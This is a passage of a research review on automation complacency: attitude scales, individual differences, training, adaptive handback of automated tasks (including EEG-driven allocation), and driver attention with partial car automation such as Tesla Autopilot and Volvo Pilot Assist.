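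The scale measures an attitude, so a high score shows only a potential for complacency. Someone who trusts machines but has only the gauges to watch has no reason to look away from them, so her attitude should do no harm. If she also has to steer and pump fuel, she must decide what to leave unwatched, and her trust may lead her to choose the gauges. On this account, high scorers should miss more failures than low scorers only when the workload is high.

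Singh (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, compared scores on the scale with the failure detection rates of 24 non-pilots, who steered and managed fuel while the computer handled the gauges. Among those who scored above the median, people with more favourable attitudes to automation caught fewer failures (r = -0.42). Extraversion was unrelated to monitoring. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who felt more energetic caught more failures at first.

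The correlation is weak evidence. A median split of 24 people leaves about 12 high scorers, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.80 to +0.20. If the scale had nothing to do with detection, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would still appear in at least one of the two halves about a third of the time. The automation's reliability was also constant for some participants and variable for others, which made a large difference to detection, so a few trusting people who happened to be in the constant group could have produced much of the correlation.

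The number of participants and the design match those of the 1993 multitask experiment, so these may be the same 24 people. Singh called the relationship modest, which seems fair. Even if the true correlation were -0.42 across the whole population, an employer who used the scale to sort applicants into above-average and below-average monitors would be right only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

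A later NASA experiment with 40 people gives the scale somewhat better support. Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, found that high scorers who used automation with constant reliability monitored worse than everyone else. High scorers whose automation varied in reliability did about as well as low scorers. A trusting attitude therefore seemed to do harm only when people had no reason to question the automation.

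But the high scorers also steered much worse, with an average tracking error of 30 compared with 16, and rated their workload higher. They steered by hand, so trust in automation does not obviously explain the poor steering. They may instead have found the tasks harder and had less attention to spare for the gauges. They were also more prone to boredom. Prinzel considered boredom proneness and absent-mindedness part of the explanation, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review reported no association between complacency and either trait.

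### The revised scale

By 2019 the original questionnaire was dated, with items about video recorders and library card catalogues. For *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues gave 12 of the questionnaire's items to 475 people online, and the answers no longer fell into the four original groups. Within three of those groups, the answers were too inconsistent for the scores to mean much. The researchers could not obtain four other items, which may have contributed to these results.

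They wrote ten new items that mention no particular technology, several of which ask the person to imagine having a lot to do. The answers formed two nearly unrelated scales:

| | Alleviating Workload | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Willingness to hand work to automation | Belief that automation needs little watching |
| Example | "Automation should be used to ease people's workload." | "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." |
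| Correlation with the 1993 scale | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with how often people said they would monitor | -0.07 | -0.38 |

A person can be keen to use automation and still intend to watch it closely. The 1993 scale seems to measure mostly keenness, which would help explain why it predicts monitoring poorly. Its correlation with intended monitoring was only -0.08.

The new Monitoring scale accounts for about 14% of the variation in intended monitoring, but Merritt and colleagues did not measure behaviour. They asked people to imagine being very busy in situations such as riding in a self-driving car, and to say how often they would check the automation. People who have just agreed that checking is a waste of time will probably not say they would check often, so some correlation was almost guaranteed. The paper also reports a figure of -0.42 for this scale, but this is a regression weight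 from a model that includes other scales, so its match with the 1993 correlation is a coincidence.

Most respondents agreed that they should pay attention to an automated aid's performance, but many also agreed that watching automation carefully takes time from more important or interesting things. Someone who holds both views might monitor well in a quiet experiment and badly in a busy one, so a general question about attitudes would not predict how well they monitor in a given experiment.

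### Confidence in one's own monitoring

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do a particular task. In Prinzel's *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002), 30 people with some flying or flight-simulator experience first did a vigilance task and rated their confidence in their ability to do it. The more confident half did no better than the rest, so the study compared people with similar measured skill but different levels of confidence.

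All of them then did the gauge, tracking and fuel tasks in four half-hour sessions. Prinzel scored monitoring with a measure that combines detections and false alarms:

$$A' = \frac{P(\text{hit}) + 1 - P(\text{false alarm})}{2}$$

On a monitoring score where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, confident people averaged 0.89 and less confident people 0.74. If false alarms were negligible, they caught about 78% and 48% of failures, respectively. The poor scores came from less confident people whose automation had constant reliability, the only group that monitored significantly worse than the others.

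This fits the idea that people rely on a machine when they trust it more than themselves. When the tasks became harder, participants could hand the steering to the computer, and 87% of the less confident people did so. None of the confident ones did, even though they rated the hard condition as very demanding. An employer who selected confident operators might get people who watch a machine carefully but refuse its help when they need it. The experiment needs repeating, though, because it had only about seven people in each combination of confidence and reliability.

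### Attention, working memory and age

Attentional control is the ability to keep attention on what matters and move it when necessary. Chen and Terrence (2009), in *Effects of imperfect automation and individual differences on concurrent performance*, studied this ability in people who acted as both gunner and robot operator in a simulated military vehicle while also handling communications. An aid pointed out targets for the gunnery task, but it tended to give false alarms for some people and miss targets for others.

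The aid's misses did more harm to people who rated their own attentional control as low, and its false alarms did more harm to those who rated it as high. This is probably because people with poor control relied on the aid and so failed to notice what it missed, while people with good control could search for themselves but began to ignore an aid that kept giving false alarms. If so, it is too simple to ask which group is more complacent.

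An aid can also narrow the performance gap between people. In *Individual Differences In Concurrent Performance Of Military And Robotics Tasks* (Chen and Terrence, 2008), people with lower spatial ability did the robot tasks as well as those with higher ability once they had help with the gunnery. The people who gain most from automation may do poorly when it fails, though spatial ability and attentional control are different.

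There is little evidence that people with better working memory, the capacity to hold and update information in mind, miss fewer failures, although it should help them remember to check the gauges while keeping track of a fuel plan. In an experiment with an automated targeting aid, working memory capacity did not predict complacency, and younger and older adults did not differ significantly. Both age groups were more complacent with the form of automation that demanded less of their working memory. In earlier work with officer cadets, Hilla and colleagues found only weak correlations between working memory and scores on the task battery.

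General studies of multitasking point to control of attention instead. *Beyond Working Memory Capacity* describes a review of 43 studies in which working memory often predicted how well people multitasked, but added less to the prediction once researchers accounted for its overlap with abilities such as updating goals. Few tasks in such studies involve supervising a machine, so these findings are at best a hint about complacency.

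Older adults have caught fewer automation failures than younger adults only when the workload was very high, which suggests that they have less spare attention rather than more trust in automation. A test with a moderate workload could therefore miss an age difference that would appear in an emergency.

### Pilots

Professionals, like beginners, can become complacent. In 1998, Singh and colleagues found that pilots caught more automation failures than non-pilots but still showed the complacency effect. Galster and Parasuraman found the effect again in 2001 among general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments. Experienced air traffic controllers have also missed conflicts after looking less at their radar.

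The pilots scored higher, but they weren't necessarily less complacent. Suppose pilots catch 95% of faults when they monitor by hand and 70% with automation, while non-pilots catch 75% and 50%. The pilots do better in both conditions, probably because steering takes less of their attention, but automation lowers each group's detection rate by 25 percentage points.

Skill at flying frees attention that a pilot could use to check the automation, but familiarity with a system that nearly always works gives her a reason not to check it. In Bailey and Scerbo's studies, monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system. A veteran pilot has plenty of both skill and familiarity, so you can't predict how well she will monitor from her years of experience alone.

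### What training can change

More practice of the same kind does not seem to help much. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation, on top of ten minutes of manual practice. People still became more complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant. An hour is short compared with a pilot's training but much longer than the practice in most of these experiments, so unfamiliarity with the tasks is unlikely to be the main cause of complacency.

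Variable-priority training teaches people to move their attention deliberately. The trainee practises all the tasks together, while the instructor periodically changes which one matters most. When researchers tested this against complacency, they found a trend towards better monitoring but no clear improvement. The training should help someone who stays with the steering out of inertia, but it would do little for someone who has decided that the gauges aren't worth checking.

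Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who did not, though still incompletely.

In the 1993 experiment, by contrast, people who experienced more failures did no better, perhaps because the task battery doesn't show people when they have missed a fault, whereas an instructor can stop the exercise and point to the gauge. Feedback may also have helped the programmers who worked with a coding agent.

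Prinzel also describes an attempt to train alertness itself. Six people watched a display of their own engagement, estimated from brain activity, and practised keeping it in a middle range. They later steered better just after the computer returned the tracking task to them, with an average error of 9.9, compared with 15.4 for six people without training and 16.9 for six who got false feedback. The trained group had also received accurate feedback on their steering, so the improvement may not have come from the brain-activity feedback. The result also doesn't show that the training helps people catch more failures.

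### Holding on to a task or switching between tasks

Psychologists distinguish a stable control mode, in which a person holds on to her main goal and resists distraction, from a flexible mode, in which she switches tasks easily but is easier to distract. In *When automation fails*, Stasch and Mack put 48 people, mostly students, into each mode in turn on OpenMATB. They used a story about stormy weather to instruct participants to put steering first, and a story about good weather to instruct them to treat all the tasks equally. After each trial, participants received a score based on how often their eyes had moved between tasks.

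This time the automated task was steering. The computer worked perfectly in some conditions and failed half the time in others, and participants steered by hand in the rest.

| Average | Flexible | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to gauges and lights | 5.37 | 4.66 |
| Correct responses to radio messages | 1.65 | 1.39 |
| Fuel deviation from target | 420 | 555 |
| Fixations on the tracking task while its automation worked perfectly | 188 | 281 |

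People in the stable mode steered more accurately in the first two seconds after the automation failed, but they did worse on every other task. The steering difference was statistically significant but small in absolute terms, since both average errors round to 0.07.

Stasch and Mack recommend a flexible mode when automation is reliable and a stable one when it isn't. Their performance results only partly support this, because the flexible mode gave better overall scores and they found no significant evidence that its advantage depended on reliability. The case for the stable mode therefore depends on how much those first seconds of steering matter compared with the fuel, radio and gauges. When an aircraft is close to the ground, they could matter more than all the other tasks.

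The eye movements are more directly relevant to complacency. When told to put steering first, people kept looking at it even when the computer did it perfectly, about 50% more often than when they treated the tasks equally. The 1993 participants had the opposite instruction, to concentrate on the tasks the computer was not doing. Some of the apparent difference in character between careful and careless monitors may therefore come from their instructions. The experiment can't show whether telling people to put the automated task first would help them catch rare, silent faults, because its automation either never failed or failed half the time, and a drifting circle is much easier to notice than a straying pointer.

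## Handing automated tasks back to the operator

Adaptive task allocation means shifting a task between a person and a machine during the work. In one form, meant to counter complacency, a computer that has been monitoring the gauges returns the job to the operator for a few minutes, then takes it over again. Afterward, the operator should watch the gauges more closely and catch more of the computer's failures.

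### Ten minutes of manual monitoring

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested the idea on the task battery. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand for three 30-minute sessions while the computer handled the gauges. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for the middle ten minutes of the second session. In another, participants took over at that point only if their monitoring had fallen short of a set standard. The control group had automation throughout.

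The detection rates here come from *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 non-pilots. In the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught about 35% of the automation's failures. The two groups eligible for a handback caught about 62% after it. In the first ten-minute block after the handback, they caught about 60%, twice the control group's rate.

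The advantage then shrank, though it is hard to tell how fast. The reported figures conflict, because people can't have averaged 62% over all four blocks if they caught 60% of failures in the first block and fewer after that. The two figures come from different chapters, so they may cover different periods. According to Morrison's summary of the research, monitoring declined about as quickly as it had at the start.

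The fixed handback and the one triggered by poor performance worked equally well, but the experiment was unlikely to show a difference. People in the second group got the task back if they detected fewer than 57% of failures. The average was 35%, so most of them must have fallen short and had the same ten minutes of manual control as the first group. Each group also probably had only about six people.

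Repeating the handback seems to prolong the gain. Another group of non-pilots took over the gauges in the fifth and eighth of twelve ten-minute blocks, and monitored better in the automated blocks after the first handback than before it. Experienced pilots also improved after a single fixed handback.

It is less clear why handbacks work. Ten minutes of finding faults by hand gives people practice and shows them what a fault looks like. It also reminds them that the experimenter cares about the gauges, and it breaks up a long session. Comparing handbacks with a ten-minute rest, or with a reminder to check the gauges, would help separate these explanations.

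### Faults missed during the handback

While the operator monitors the gauges by hand, she will miss some faults that the computer would have caught. Suppose there are 16 faults in each block and the computer catches 14, as in the more reliable condition of the 1993 experiments. People in those experiments caught about 75% of faults by hand, so she would catch about 12.

| Block | Share the operator catches | Faults that she and the computer both miss |
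|---|---|---|
| Automated, before the handback | 35% of 2 | 1.3 |
| Manual | 75% of 16 | 4.0 |
| Automated, after the handback | 62% of 2 | 0.8 |

The manual block adds 2.7 missed faults, then prevents about 0.54 in each later block. The improvement would have to last five blocks to offset the added misses. The experiment had only four, and the improvement was fading.

When the computer catches only 9 faults in 16, a handback reduces missed faults immediately, from about 4.6 per block to 4.0 during the handback and 2.7 afterwards. Handbacks therefore look least attractive where the automation is most reliable, which is also where people monitor worst. A designer could prevent many of the misses during a handback by having the computer continue monitoring and correct any fault the operator has not dealt with after a few seconds.

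### What should trigger a change

Researchers usually distinguish four kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A hostile aircraft appears, and the computer takes over some defensive measures | Ignores how busy the operator is |
| Measured performance | An operator's detection rate drops below 57% | Needs frequent responses to measure |
| Physiological signal | Brain activity suggests low alertness | Depends on how well the signal reflects the mental state |
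| Model of the operator | The computer returns the gauges after 40 minutes, when people in general monitor badly | Ignores how this particular person is doing |

The performance trigger is the most direct guide to complacency, but it won't work if the automation hardly ever fails, because an operator who has had no failures to catch has no detection rate. A designer could insert artificial faults and count how many the operator notices, though the operator might learn to tell them from real ones.

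Physiological signals are attractive because a sensor can record them even when the operator is doing nothing. Most of the work below uses brain activity, but Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared heart rate and performance as triggers.

Designers can also combine triggers. A critical event could start a change only if the operator's workload was already high, for example.

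### A loop driven by brain activity

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Alert people tend to show more fast beta waves, while less alert or drowsy people tend to show more of the slower alpha and theta waves. In 1995, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome compared several ways of calculating engagement from these waves and found that the ratio of beta to the sum of alpha and theta worked best.

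Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, used this ratio to decide who should steer on the task battery. Their system worked like this:

1. The participant sat quietly while the computer recorded her average engagement as a baseline.
2. During the task, the computer measured the power of each kind of wave at four places on her scalp and calculated $E = 20\,\beta/(\alpha+\theta)$.
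3. It averaged $E$ over the last 20 seconds and updated the average every two seconds, leaving out stretches with too much electrical noise.
4. If $E$ was below her baseline, she had to steer. If it was above, the computer steered.

The system uses negative feedback, like a thermostat. Steering should raise a participant's engagement until the computer takes over, and then her engagement should drop until she gets the joystick back. As a test, participants also did a 16-minute trial with the rule reversed, so the computer steered when they were already disengaged.

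Twelve people controlled the system with their own brain activity. Another twelve each got an exact copy of one of those people's schedules, and twelve more got a random schedule with a similar number of switches. Averaged over both rules, the results were:

| Who or what set the schedule | Tracking error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own brain activity | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Another person's brain activity | 11.06 | 88.0 |
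| Chance | 10.45 | 88.5 |

The benefit came from the thermostat rule. If the two comparison groups did about equally well under both rules, the paper's other averages imply that people who controlled the system had a tracking error of about 5 and a workload rating of about 41 with the thermostat rule, compared with about 12 and 86 with the reversed rule.

Under the thermostat rule, steering switched between the operator and the automation about 69 times in 16 minutes, or every 14 seconds. People with copied schedules had just as many switches, so frequent switching alone can't explain the benefit, and timing seems to have mattered. But the study had no group that steered the whole time, so some of the difference could be harm from badly timed switches in the comparison groups.

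Average engagement was about the same under both rules, so the system doesn't seem to have made people more alert overall. It may have helped by giving them the steering when they had attention to spare.

The experiment did not test complacency, because participants had no gauges to watch. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues restored the gauges and fuel task and used a similar loop to switch the steering. Students whose own brain activity set the schedule caught 87% of the gauge automation's failures, and students with copied schedules caught 77%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 18 people in each group the study could have missed a real gain of that size.

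The loop may have helped people with trusting attitudes to automation. High scorers on the Complacency Potential Rating Scale were worse than low scorers at recalling the readings on some extra instruments when they had someone else's schedule, but about as good when their own brain activity set the schedule.

### Forced handovers in the Army battery

The Army's 2024 version of the battery can force a handover from the operator to the computer. According to Vogl and colleagues, the program continuously scores each task and compares the score with a threshold the researcher chooses. If performance drops below the threshold, the computer takes over the task, and the operator can't take it back until performance has stabilised. The researcher can also schedule a takeover or use a flashing light to suggest that the operator turn on the automation.

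The rule for ending a takeover relies on a good score, but while the computer is doing the task, that score presumably reflects the computer's work. It is therefore little evidence that the operator is ready to resume.

The Army program and the 1996 experiment respond to poor performance in opposite ways, and either could be right. An operator who misses gauge faults because she has stopped paying attention may need the gauges back. If she misses them because she is busy with a fuel tank that is about to run dry, returning the gauges would add to her work, and she would do better with more automation. Both situations can produce the same detection rate, so a safer system would also estimate her workload and return the gauges only when she was monitoring badly and had time to spare.

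### Switching costs and the loss of control

Each change of control takes some attention, because the operator has to notice it, work out the state of the task and pick up where the computer left off. In an experiment in Morrison's report, people could hand the steering to the computer for two minutes at a time, and did so between 3 and 10 times in a 20-minute session. In other sessions, the computer took over and handed back the steering on a schedule copied from another participant. In preliminary results, performance was worse with more switches. But people who were struggling may have asked for help more often, so the switches may not have caused all of the difference.

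Slower switching did no visible harm. Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 non-pilots work by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten, then by hand again for ten. The participants did about 4% better in the last block than in the first, although practice could explain a gain that small.

Results with very fast switching are mixed. Prinzel and colleagues describe two small studies in which people steered better when control changed every 15 seconds than when it changed every 30 or 60, but in one study participants also rated the fastest schedule as more demanding.

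Operators may also resent the changes. Bailey and colleagues cite earlier findings that people strongly prefer to keep manual control, even over tasks they could automate. A forced takeover like the Army's goes against that preference. A handback returns control to the operator, but she may not want it if the task is dull and she was relying on the computer to do it.

### Should the operator decide?

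Letting the operator decide would avoid some of this resentment, but it gives her the extra job of watching her own performance and judging when she needs help. In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let students press a key to automate the steering for ten seconds. These students managed fuel worse than students who got the same schedule of automation without asking for it, and they rated their workload at 73 out of 100, compared with 61 for the others.

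In the steering experiment in Morrison's report, by contrast, switching did less harm when people chose the moment themselves. The two results may differ because the computer in that experiment warned people before it changed control, and because each automated spell lasted two minutes instead of ten seconds, so people had fewer decisions to make.

Tired operators may be poor judges of when they need help. In another chapter of the same report, Harris, Hancock and Arthur found that people who were managing fuel badly late in a session seldom turned on the automation, although earlier the people with the largest errors had used it most.

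A compromise is to let the computer choose and the operator overrule it. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes such a system, which improved performance in simulated control of a robot arm. Morrison's report describes a test of this idea for handbacks, where some people could refuse to take the gauges back. Early results showed no clear advantage for any version.

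Complacency in particular is a good reason not to leave the handback decision entirely to the operator. An operator who has stopped checking the gauges doesn't know what she has missed, so she has little reason to ask for the task back. It seems more sensible for the computer to propose a handback and let her postpone it if she is busy.

### Keeping part of the task manual

Designers can avoid repeated handovers by dividing a task permanently, so that the operator always does some of it. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested this with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots steered the aircraft and monitored lights and gauges themselves throughout. A further task, targeting, involved finding targets on the ground, choosing a weapon for each and firing it. In one condition the computer did all of the targeting. In another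 it found and identified the target, but the pilot had to fire.

Pilots responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average when they kept the firing decision, compared with 3.81 seconds when the computer did everything. But they steered more accurately with full automation. (The paper's printed averages for manual and automated steering suggest that automation made steering worse. They are probably swapped, because the text and the chart both show an improvement.)

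This modestly supports keeping people involved. The difference in response time only just reached statistical significance, and neither kind of automation produced response times significantly different from those of fully manual work. Hancock had also expected pilots to find full automation more stressful, because they were responsible for a weapon they didn't control. The pilots' workload ratings showed no such difference, though each trial lasted only four or six minutes.

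Some tasks are harder to divide. When researchers in Morrison's program divided the gauge task between operator and computer, workload rose and operators were less aware of how well the automation was doing. Operators had to spot each fault and then decide whether they or the computer should fix it, which may take more thought than fixing it.

### Real work and rare failures

These experiments do not establish that handbacks improve monitoring outside the laboratory. Some were experienced pilots, but all the participants used simulators, in sessions of a couple of hours at most. The more recent work on the Army battery, such as Ranes and colleagues' experiment with military aviators, mainly concerns when people should get more help.

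The evidence on rare failures is weaker still. The 1996 participants faced enough failures in each ten-minute block for researchers to track their detection rates. Hancock's pilots faced only one targeting failure in each fully automated trial and nearly always noticed it, but they knew they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly.

A single handback is unlikely to help with a failure that comes weeks later, since the gain began to fade within 40 minutes. An operator could take the gauges back repeatedly, but on the schedule non-pilots followed, the second handback came 20 minutes after the first ended. If she kept to that pattern all day, she would do a third of the monitoring by hand.

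## Drivers who do other things while the car drives

A car with partial driving automation, which engineers call Level 2, steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and step in when the car makes a mistake. Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist work this way, and so does Tesla's Full Self-Driving, despite its name. With conditional automation, or Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car prompts her to take over. *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, from SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, calls this prompt a take-over request.

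The main difference is that a Level 3 car is supposed to detect the problem and ask the driver to take over. A driver who is reading then has to hear the request, look up and work out what is going on. A Level 2 driver may get no warning when her car fails to detect an obstacle, so she has to notice it herself. She is in much the same position as the volunteer with the silent gauges, except that at 70 mph her car covers 31 metres every second.

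Drivers also choose their second task, whereas volunteers in a laboratory do the one they are given. A driver can pick up her phone on an empty stretch of highway and put it down when traffic gets heavier. In one simulator study, 49 people could use in-car entertainment while driving manually or with a highly automated system. With automation, they used it more and looked at the road less, but they paid more attention to the road in heavy traffic.

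This freedom makes field data hard to interpret. Crash records will make phones look safer than they are if people mostly use their phones when the road is easy, and more dangerous than they are if reckless drivers use their phones most.

### Drivers with no second task

*Automatisch rijden*, a talk by De Waard on automated driving, describes a simulator experiment he published with three colleagues in 1999. Twenty people drove both by hand and in an automated car that either led a tightly spaced line of cars or followed in it. In an emergency test, another car merged in front, the automation failed to slow down, and half of the drivers did not take over.

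Multitasking does not explain this result, because de Waard's outline of the experiment includes no second task and the drivers filled in their questionnaires after the rides. Their heart rates and ratings suggested that automation had made them less alert, which fits underload better. But with 20 people, the true share who would fail to respond could be anywhere from about 27 to 73%. The automated car had also driven only a quarter of a second behind other cars, or about seven metres at 100 km/h, so some drivers may have thought a very short gap was normal.

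Researchers at Volvo Cars studied the same problem in three test-track experiments published in 2018. The 106 participants, all Volvo employees, each followed another car for half an hour in a vehicle that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved around an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it. Participants could not use their phones. Everyone looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, 11 people looked away for more than eight seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In this experiment, the car braked by itself.

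The other 76 drivers were in a car that did not brake for the obstacle. They had clearer instructions and got a reminder if they looked away for too long. Sixty of them also had training that covered obstacles the car would not detect. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle. Thirty drivers had reminders to keep their hands on the wheel as well as their eyes on the road. Nine of them crashed, seven with their hands on the wheel.

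The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. Many said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle or realised too late that it wouldn't. These drivers resemble the Boeing pilots who looked at the wrong autopilot mode and did nothing. A driver who watches the road as instructed but misjudges what her car will do is not complacent under Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, because she has met the standard for monitoring.

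Looking away still seems to have mattered. In the last experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away from the road during the final five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so some may have used trust to explain a crash that had other causes. A few also said hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous, which would be a poor assumption on a public road.

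The second experiment is also relevant to the first-failure effect, because one obvious failure did not put every driver on guard against a different kind. Fifteen minutes before the garbage bag appeared, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing about it. Five of the 16 later hit the bag.

### Adding a second task

Another simulator experiment comes closer to the comparison the battery studies lacked. Fifty people drove both by hand and with high automation, with and without a game of Twenty Questions. Without the game, they responded to critical incidents about equally well in both modes. They did worst when they had to take back control from the automation while playing.

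This finding supports the multitasking account. Because the game was spoken, the harm did not depend on drivers looking at a second display. The finding doesn't contradict the Volvo results, because an emergency the driver knows she must handle differs from one she expects the car to handle.

Whether drivers react to a failure also depends on how noticeable it is. In two Delft simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 people, drivers did a second task and had to intervene about every three minutes. They responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often did not react when the automation failed.

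### Four weeks with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have together studied what people do when they take such cars home. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues analysed video of 29 people from the Boston area who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steers within the lane but requires the driver to keep a hand on the wheel.

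Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of highway driving time people spent doing each thing in the first two weeks and the last two. The "other activity" column covers anything that needed the driver's hands and eyes, such as eating, grooming, using a phone or adjusting the car's controls.

| Group and mode | Other activity | Manipulating a phone | Both hands off the wheel |
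|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 people), by hand | 12.1% → 16.8% | 0.3% → 1.7% | 0.3% → 0.6% |
| A, Pilot Assist | 5.7% → 18.8% | 1.3% → 6.3% | 0.5% → 6.2% |
| B (10 people), by hand | 12.8% → 9.6% | 0.4% → 0.3% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| B, Pilot Assist | 7.4% → 24.7% | 0.6% → 0.0% | 0.1% → 0.0% |
| C (9 people), by hand | 15.2% → 18.7% | 0.4% → 0.7% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| C, Pilot Assist | 31.8% → 33.7% | 0.8% → 0.4% | 1.5% → 2.0% |

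At first, Groups A and B did fewer other things while using Pilot Assist than while driving by hand, but by the last two weeks they did more. From the start, Group C spent about a third of its time with Pilot Assist doing something else.

The rise in phone use in group A is weak evidence. The group's ten drivers together used Pilot Assist on highways for only about an hour during the last two weeks. They used their phones for 6.3% of that time, which is roughly four minutes, or about seven spells at the average length of 33 seconds. The increase was not statistically significant, and the other two groups showed no such rise.

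Hands-off driving increased significantly in group A. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, based on an earlier analysis of this group, reports that after a month, people were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. But they still had at least one hand on the wheel about 94% of the time.

Most of the evidence comes from Group C, which used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours. Its members seldom tapped at their phones but held them for 9% of all their highway driving. They also drove on highways more than the other groups, and their training had emphasised the benefits of the system. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that Reagan could not say whether the software updates caused the differences between groups.

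The researchers also did not decide when people turned Pilot Assist on. A driver may switch it on because they want to eat a sandwich, in which case the automation did not create the distraction. The growth over time in groups A and B is harder to explain this way, though people could also have learned to reserve the system for times when they wanted to do something else.

The study did not measure crashes. Reagan and colleagues point out that eating or using a phone should be safer with the car's help than without it, all else being equal, but that nobody has demonstrated this. The extra distraction could easily cancel out the benefit. If Pilot Assist halved the risk of each distracted minute, a driver who was distracted twice as often would have the same total risk from distraction as before.

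### How drivers learn the timing of reminders

Most cars with partial automation try to check that the driver is paying attention. Some have sensors that detect turning force or a hand on the steering wheel, and some have a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head. If the driver seems inattentive, the car shows a message, then adds sounds, and may eventually slow down and prevent the driver from using the automation again.

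In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation adapted to such reminders. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through the force on the steering wheel. It first flashed a blue light and a message, then beeped, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

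| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Number of lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond before the alerts got unpleasant. But in the seconds around a first-stage alert, the share of time they had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by nine points, as did the share they spent doing things unrelated to driving. After an alert ended, drivers who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner than at the start.

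Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the system alerted them. They also see the drop in lockouts as a sign that firm safeguards can improve behaviour. Both conclusions can be true, but fewer lockouts do not mean that drivers became more attentive overall. By the model's estimates, drivers spent about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles under some kind of alert in the first week and about 17 in the fourth.

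The researchers examined only the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after each alert, so they could not say how distracted people were during the rest of a trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so much of the fall in lockouts may be due to that person's learning.

A steering sensor is a poor measure of attention. In 52% of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers cleared 126 alerts with a knee or another part of the body. The alerts also drew drivers' eyes to the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage alert but only 56% of the time during it.

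In the earlier model of sensible monitoring, an operator looks as often as the risk of a failure justifies. These reminders instead encourage a driver to respond as often as the sensor requires, which has little to do with when the car is likely to make a mistake. They may still be better than no reminder, since they limit how long she can ignore the car.

### What a camera can add

A camera can check whether the driver is facing the road, which a steering sensor cannot. The Volvo test-track experiments suggest how much this might help. Typically, 11.3% of glances away from the road lasted more than two seconds among drivers without reminders, compared with 7.0% among the first group with reminders. Nobody in that first group looked away for more than eight seconds.

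These results may overstate how well a real camera system would work. For the group that got reminders, a researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered them, so sunglasses and poor light probably caused fewer errors than they would for software. These drivers also had clearer instructions than those without reminders, which could explain part of the difference. They watched the road better, but this did not prevent the crashes.

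In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Mueller says that many vehicles do not adequately check whether the driver is looking at the road, and that many reminders to pay attention come too late or are too weak.

Designers can also make it easier for drivers to keep steering. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane, while the General Motors and Tesla systems that Mueller studied stop centering the car. Mueller, who surveyed 1,260 owners for IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, suggests that drivers may hesitate to intervene if they have to reactivate the system each time. This is plausible, but the owners reported their own behaviour and had chosen their own cars, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of the design.

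### The Mountain View crash

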